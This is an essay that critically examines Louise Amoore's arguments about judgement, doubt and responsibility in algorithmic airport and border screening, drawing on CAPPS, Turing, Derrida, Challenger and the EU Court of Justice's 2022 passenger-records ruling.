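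Suppose designers had records of three past attackers and their rule flagged all three. A rule that misses 60% of attackers would flag all three by luck about one time in 16. To be 95% confident that a rule catches at least nine attackers in ten, the designers would need to see it flag 29 in a row. They also could not have used those attackers in writing the rule, because a rule made to fit a case will catch it. Amoore points out that agencies build their rules from past plots: the rule about two tickets bought on one card for separate seats comes from September 11, and the rule about a long stay in Pakistan comes from the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives.

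Amoore's account of American airport screening before 2001 shows that a procedure can work as written and still fail. The system, called CAPPS, flagged nine of the September 11 hijackers. At the time, a flag led only to extra precautions with checked luggage, because officials had in mind bombs like the one that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. Amoore writes that one of the nine, Mohamed Atta, escaped further attention because he had no checked luggage. He did have some, and the commission that investigated the attacks reported that staff held it back until he had boarded. This correction strengthens her example, because it shows that CAPPS gave a definite result and staff acted on it, but the precaution was meant for someone who would put a bomb on a plane and stay behind.

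### Choosing the machine

Turing's letters to Newman offer Amoore a better argument. Newman had suggested that the point of formal logic was to find proofs that a machine could check. Turing replied, in about 1940, that if Newman meant one fixed machine, we would have to "resign ourselves" to never solving some problems. He preferred to imagine many machines, each allowing different proofs, some closer to the truth than others. He wrote that "the choice of a proof checking machine involves intuition." Copeland calls this the multi-machine picture of mathematics, in which mathematicians use intuition to choose the machine and the rest is mechanical.

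A screening rule can likewise sort every passenger who arrives, but that does not show it was the right rule to install. An agency could have software choose among rules by scoring each one on past data, but somebody would then have to choose the data and the scoring method. However many layers of software the agency adds, the top one is there because a person chose it or because nobody thought about it. This argument does not depend on an infinite class of cases or an impossible procedure, so the objections to Amoore's original step do not apply to it.

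The comparison with mathematics holds only as an analogy, though. In mathematics, a theorem guarantees that no machine will ever be enough. At the airport, the problem is just that a rule cannot be used to justify choosing it, which is equally true of an insurer's tariff. But an insurer with a bad tariff finds out within a few years, because the claims come in, while a border agency may never find out that it chose a bad rule. Amoore was wrong to treat the shortage of data as a missing decision procedure, but the shortage does matter to her case, because it leaves officials with very little evidence for correcting their choice of rule.

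Turing also thought that mathematicians have "a fairly definite idea of a true formula", which gives them a target when they choose a machine. Officials choosing a border rule have no such single target. Suppose one rule catches nine attackers in ten and stops 100,000 innocent people, and another catches six in ten and stops 10,000. Nobody could work out which rule to prefer from these figures alone, even if better data made them more reliable. The choice depends on how much harm to innocent travellers is acceptable for a better chance of stopping an attack, and an official who installs either rule takes a position on that.

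## Decision in the 2014 article and in Amoore's later work

In *Security and the Incalculable*, Amoore argues that a screening rule hides the judgement behind it once officials have installed it. The software applies the rule to every passenger, and nobody at the airport has to reconsider or defend that judgement. In her words, the grammar of security calculation "effaces the aporia, the difficulty and fallibility of arriving at a judgement". An aporia is an impasse in reasoning.

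Amoore also argues that this closes the public space for dissent, because people can only raise objections that the procedure provides for. A traveller who has never been to Pakistan might show that her record is wrong, but one who spent three months there with her grandmother has no way of telling the software that the visit should never have counted against her. Amoore calls the second objection a claim from "a place not registered within the grammar".

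### What CAPPS left to people

Amoore uses CAPPS as an example of how a past event becomes fixed in a procedure. Its flags affected only checked luggage because of the Lockerbie bombing. In the 2014 article, she adds that the successor systems, CAPPS II and Secure Flight, treated having no checked luggage as a sign of risk in itself, a change that reflected a newer attack.

The commission that investigated September 11 gave a further reason for the luggage policy. Until airlines computerised the system in 1997, staff also searched the hand luggage of selected passengers. The authorities dropped this mainly because they were worried about discrimination and delays. So people had weighed fairness and speed against security, which is the kind of judgement that Amoore says a procedure hides. But that judgement was part of a separate policy, not the algorithm. CAPPS chose the passengers and the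 policy determined what happened to them, so officials could have brought back the searches without changing any code.

Human suspicion had no greater effect under the same policy. At Dulles airport, near Washington, an airline agent picked out two of the hijackers, the brothers Nawaf and Salem al-Hazmi, as suspicious. One had no photo identification and could not understand English. Staff held their bags until the brothers had boarded, as they would have after a computer flag. The agent had judged an individual case, as Amoore would want, but could take no further action.

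### Derrida on following a rule

The idea that following a rule falls short of deciding comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In *Force of Law*, Derrida (1990) argues that a judge who merely applies the law acts legally but is "a calculating machine", and we cannot call the decision just or responsible. Nor can we if the judge ignores the law and improvises. The judge has to take the rule into account and then decide whether to affirm it in this case, as if inventing it. Cases differ, and no rule is guaranteed to fit the next one.

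Derrida uses "the ordeal of the undecidable" to describe having to decide when the rules do not settle the matter. More information would not remove the difficulty, because even somebody with unlimited time and knowledge would at some point have to stop deliberating and act. Turing's undecidable problems are different, because every case has a right answer but no single method can find them all.

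Derrida's account of decision is hard to use as a test of real officials, such as border guards, because he holds that we can never say a decision is just, or even be sure that a decision took place rather than a hidden calculation. He is more useful to Amoore when he writes that "the decision to calculate is not of the order of the calculable". An agency can calculate which passengers to stop, but it remains responsible for choosing to calculate.

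The publisher's description of Amoore's 2013 book lists Derrida among the thinkers she reinterprets. The 2014 article uses the word "aporia" and the phrase "undecidable in advance" without citing him, so a reader could easily think Turing's theorem had proved Derrida's point. Amoore does cite him in *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019), where she quotes *Force of Law*, via the literary theorist Thomas Keenan, on decisions that "act in the night of non-knowledge and non-rule". She takes the phrase "decision worthy of the name" from Derrida's *The Gift of Death*. Her argument is sounder when it rests on Derrida, because a claim about responsibility does not need a theorem about computation.

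### From written rules to learned ones

In the systems Amoore studied before 2014, people wrote the rules. In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and Raley (2017) write that the data-mining software of 2001 looked for patterns in transactions, which became rules for detecting future events. They write that later machine-learning systems can find new rules and apply them without that intermediate step.

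Suppose designers have 100,000 past passenger records, each labelled "of interest" or "not of interest". The software starts by giving every item in a record an arbitrary weight. It then repeatedly predicts the labels, compares its predictions with the real ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule such as "if third-party payment and one-way, then flag", and the finished model may not contain one. Amoore agrees in an interview, Eurozine's *The politics of artificial intelligence*, that the software also needs a constant supply of travellers to learn from.

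Amoore and Raley list some of the choices that still require human judgement, such as which data to train on, which algorithm to use, where to set the threshold and how to test the model before releasing it. Somebody also has to supply the labels, which designers call the "ground truth". If the labels record whom officers stopped in the past, the model learns whom officers tend to stop, which may have little to do with who is dangerous.

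But the judgement becomes harder to find and correct in a learned model. The e-Borders designers could identify the rule that was flagging injured skiers and write an exception. With a learned model, they would probably have to add new examples and retrain it, and the new weights might change the scores of passengers on quite different routes.

Amoore and Raley ask who or what authorises a security decision made in this way, and answer that a composite of people and software does. They therefore distrust the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who checks the output, because an analyst "cannot meaningfully access" the process that brought a name to the screen. Their answer fairly describes how a flag comes about, but nobody can discipline or sue a composite. Some person or team made each choice on their list, and an agency could record who made it.

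### Many possibilities, one output

Amoore interviewed people who design neural networks for border and immigration control for *Doubt and the Algorithm* (titled *Doubtful Algorithms* in the accepted manuscript). One told her that he "plays with" his networks and takes each experimental model to the uniformed border team in the next building. Small changes to the weights raise or lower the risk scores. A textbook that Amoore quotes advises designers to set a model's sensitivity partly by how many alarms the staff can handle, so whether a passenger is flagged may depend on staffing.

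In Amoore's account, all this uncertainty disappears when the network outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose one version of a model gives a passenger 0.62 and an equally reasonable version gives 0.57. If the agency happens to use the first, with a threshold of 0.6, the guard sees the same flag as for a passenger who scored 0.99. Amoore writes that the decision is "placed beyond doubt", although there was a great deal of uncertainty in the model that produced it.

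In this example, most of the doubt is lost when the threshold turns the score into a flag, since a score of 0.62 looks much less certain than one of 0.99. An agency could show guards the score, or run 100 versions of the model and report that only 55 of them flagged the passenger. This would meet part of Amoore's demand that doubt stay visible. It would not address doubt about whether the agency should be looking for such passengers at all, because all 100 versions would have learned from the same labels.

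Amoore's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the seals for the booster rockets, warned NASA not to launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. It was near freezing, but NASA's managers thought the evidence on temperature was incomplete and went ahead. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, later asked engineers to write down the chance of a failure on slips of paper. The seal engineers put it at 1 in 25 and the engine specialists at 1 in 200, while NASA's official figure was 1 in 100,000.

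Amoore says that Feynman wanted to dramatise the "incalculability" of the risk rather than correct the figure. The commission's data suggest that a better calculation would have helped. Seals were damaged on all four flights where they were at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so the engineers' doubts also gave a much better estimate of the risk.

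Amoore is right that the decision to launch Challenger did not reflect the engineers' doubts. But managers overruled the engineers in a discussion, not because of an algorithm. She also writes that the commission rejected Feynman's account of the seals, but the commission named the failed seal as the cause of the accident in its report.

### *Cloud Ethics* and its critics

In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) develops this argument at book length. According to the review *For cloud ethics*, she holds that algorithms close off politics in two ways. They condense many possibilities into one output, which limits what people can know, and then shape the future based on that output, which limits what people can do. For example, if an applicant is refused a visa because of a high risk score, they never make the journey, so nobody finds out whether the score was wrong.

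Amoore does not think that publishing the code would solve this. According to Theory, Culture & Society's *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, one of her cases is United States v. Kevin Johnson, in which an analysis of the source code revealed no racial prejudice. The software was a New York program for interpreting mixed DNA samples. But a defence expert who read the code found that the program left some data out of its calculations without notifying users, which a defendant would want to know.

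Amoore wants "partial accounts", in which designers and officials admit what a system cannot do. In the 2019 manuscript she imagines a face-matching algorithm reporting that it fails in 14% of cases because of the lighting. This is an error rate, and in 2014 she had said that such evidence could not support a political challenge to security calculation.

In a review forum on the book, introduced by Dwyer and O'Grady, the geographer Emily Gilbert asks whether this approach avoids "holding to account the effects of algorithms". She points out that armies do not stop investing in algorithms when they learn that the algorithms are partial and complex, and may even invest more. Pip Thornton, another contributor, wants more attention to the technology companies that own and profit from the systems.

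Amoore replies in the same forum that partial accounts give people more places to look for responsibility. When Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software, for instance, she wanted people to ask which other kinds of recognition would spread instead. She calls the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient. The question she is "most regularly asked" is how to resist. Her answer is to refuse the use of calculation to infer people's futures and to "amplify the unattributable", meaning whatever in a person the data cannot capture.

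It is hard to see how a guard with a flagged traveller and a queue waiting could use this advice. It makes more sense for the people being scored, and Amoore points to one case in which they won. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm set A-level grades for students in England. Students protested, and the government abandoned the results within days. They had grounds to object because their teachers had also assessed them and many could see that the algorithm had marked them down, whereas a traveller taken aside by a guard has no second score for comparison.

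### Models that nobody wrote

Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, argues more broadly that states now understand political problems themselves as machine-learning problems. Her examples include trials of algorithmic immigration and welfare systems and the use of deep learning in the pandemic. She argues that the features and clusters in such models no longer have any tie to ideas of a good society, because the system only searches for the best mathematical function. This makes the problem of dissent worse than it was in 2014, because a critic could object to a written rule that contained the word "Pakistan", but a feature deep inside a network may have no name.

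Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024), in *A world model*, extend the analysis to generative AI, from early models such as BERT to ChatGPT. The claim about a single output fits these systems less well. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers. An official who asked a model ten times to assess the same visa application might get "low risk" seven times and "high risk" three times. That would make the doubt visible, but a busy official will probably ask only once. The official would then see a single answer more because of how people use the system than because of how it works.

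In the 2014 article, intuition belonged to people such as the customs officer, and designers tried to copy it into rules. The cultural theorist Carolyn Pedwell argues in *Speculative machines and us* (2022) that intuition is now spread across people and machines, citing Amoore's reading of Turing on intuition and ingenuity in *Cloud Ethics*. On this view, software that anticipates what somebody wants is acting intuitively. That describes a learned model better than the 2014 account does, because nobody supplied the model's guesses. But an interviewer could ask the customs officer why a sailor's odd journey was harmless, and there is no such person to ask about a model's guess.

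### Whether the rule decides

Airline passenger screening in the EU is a test case for how much the software decides. Under a 2016 directive, each EU country has a unit that checks passenger records against databases and risk criteria. Officials may not rely on the automated check alone to make a decision that seriously affects a passenger. The EU Court of Justice examined the system in its judgment of 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). It noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches had found at least five out of six to be wrong.

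So people overruled the software most of the time. This counts against Amoore's description of the human in the loop as "an impossible figure" who can never meaningfully engage with the doubts inside the calculation. A reviewer does not need to understand a model's weights to discover that a passenger only shares a name with a suspect. But reviewers judge only the people the software flags. If it flags 1,200 passengers in a million, they might clear 1,000 and pass on 200, and nobody looks at the other 998,800. As with the e-Borders rules, reviewers can correct the software's false alarms but not its misses.

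The court also saw rules fixed in advance as a protection for passengers. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. With such a system, a passenger might never find out why it had produced a match, and so could not challenge the match effectively in court. The court therefore saw a fixed procedure as giving passengers something definite to dispute, whereas Amoore had blamed it in 2014 for closing the space for dissent.

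The court required the criteria to be free of direct and indirect discrimination, and to take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as against. A judge applying that standard can ask whether a long family visit to Pakistan should count at all, an objection the software could not take into account. This weakens a reply Amoore could make, that a passenger who disputes a match is still arguing inside the grammar. Her claim holds better where agencies keep their criteria secret. Even under this ruling, passengers need not see the criteria during the administrative stage, though they must be able to understand how the system works, and a judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence.

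The court also required countries to give human reviewers clear criteria, so that they treat passengers alike, and to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to systems that assess the risk posed by travellers. The people overseeing these systems must be able to override the output and must know that people tend to trust it too much. Such laws can give an official the authority to disagree with a flag, which the agent at Dulles effectively lacked, but they cannot ensure that the official thinks about the case before agreeing.

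The ruling left the directive in force, and its wording may also permit learned models. Designers could train a model on past records, freeze its weights and submit it to officials for approval, so that nothing changed afterwards without human review. The officials would then approve thousands of weights, perhaps without being able to explain what any of them represented.
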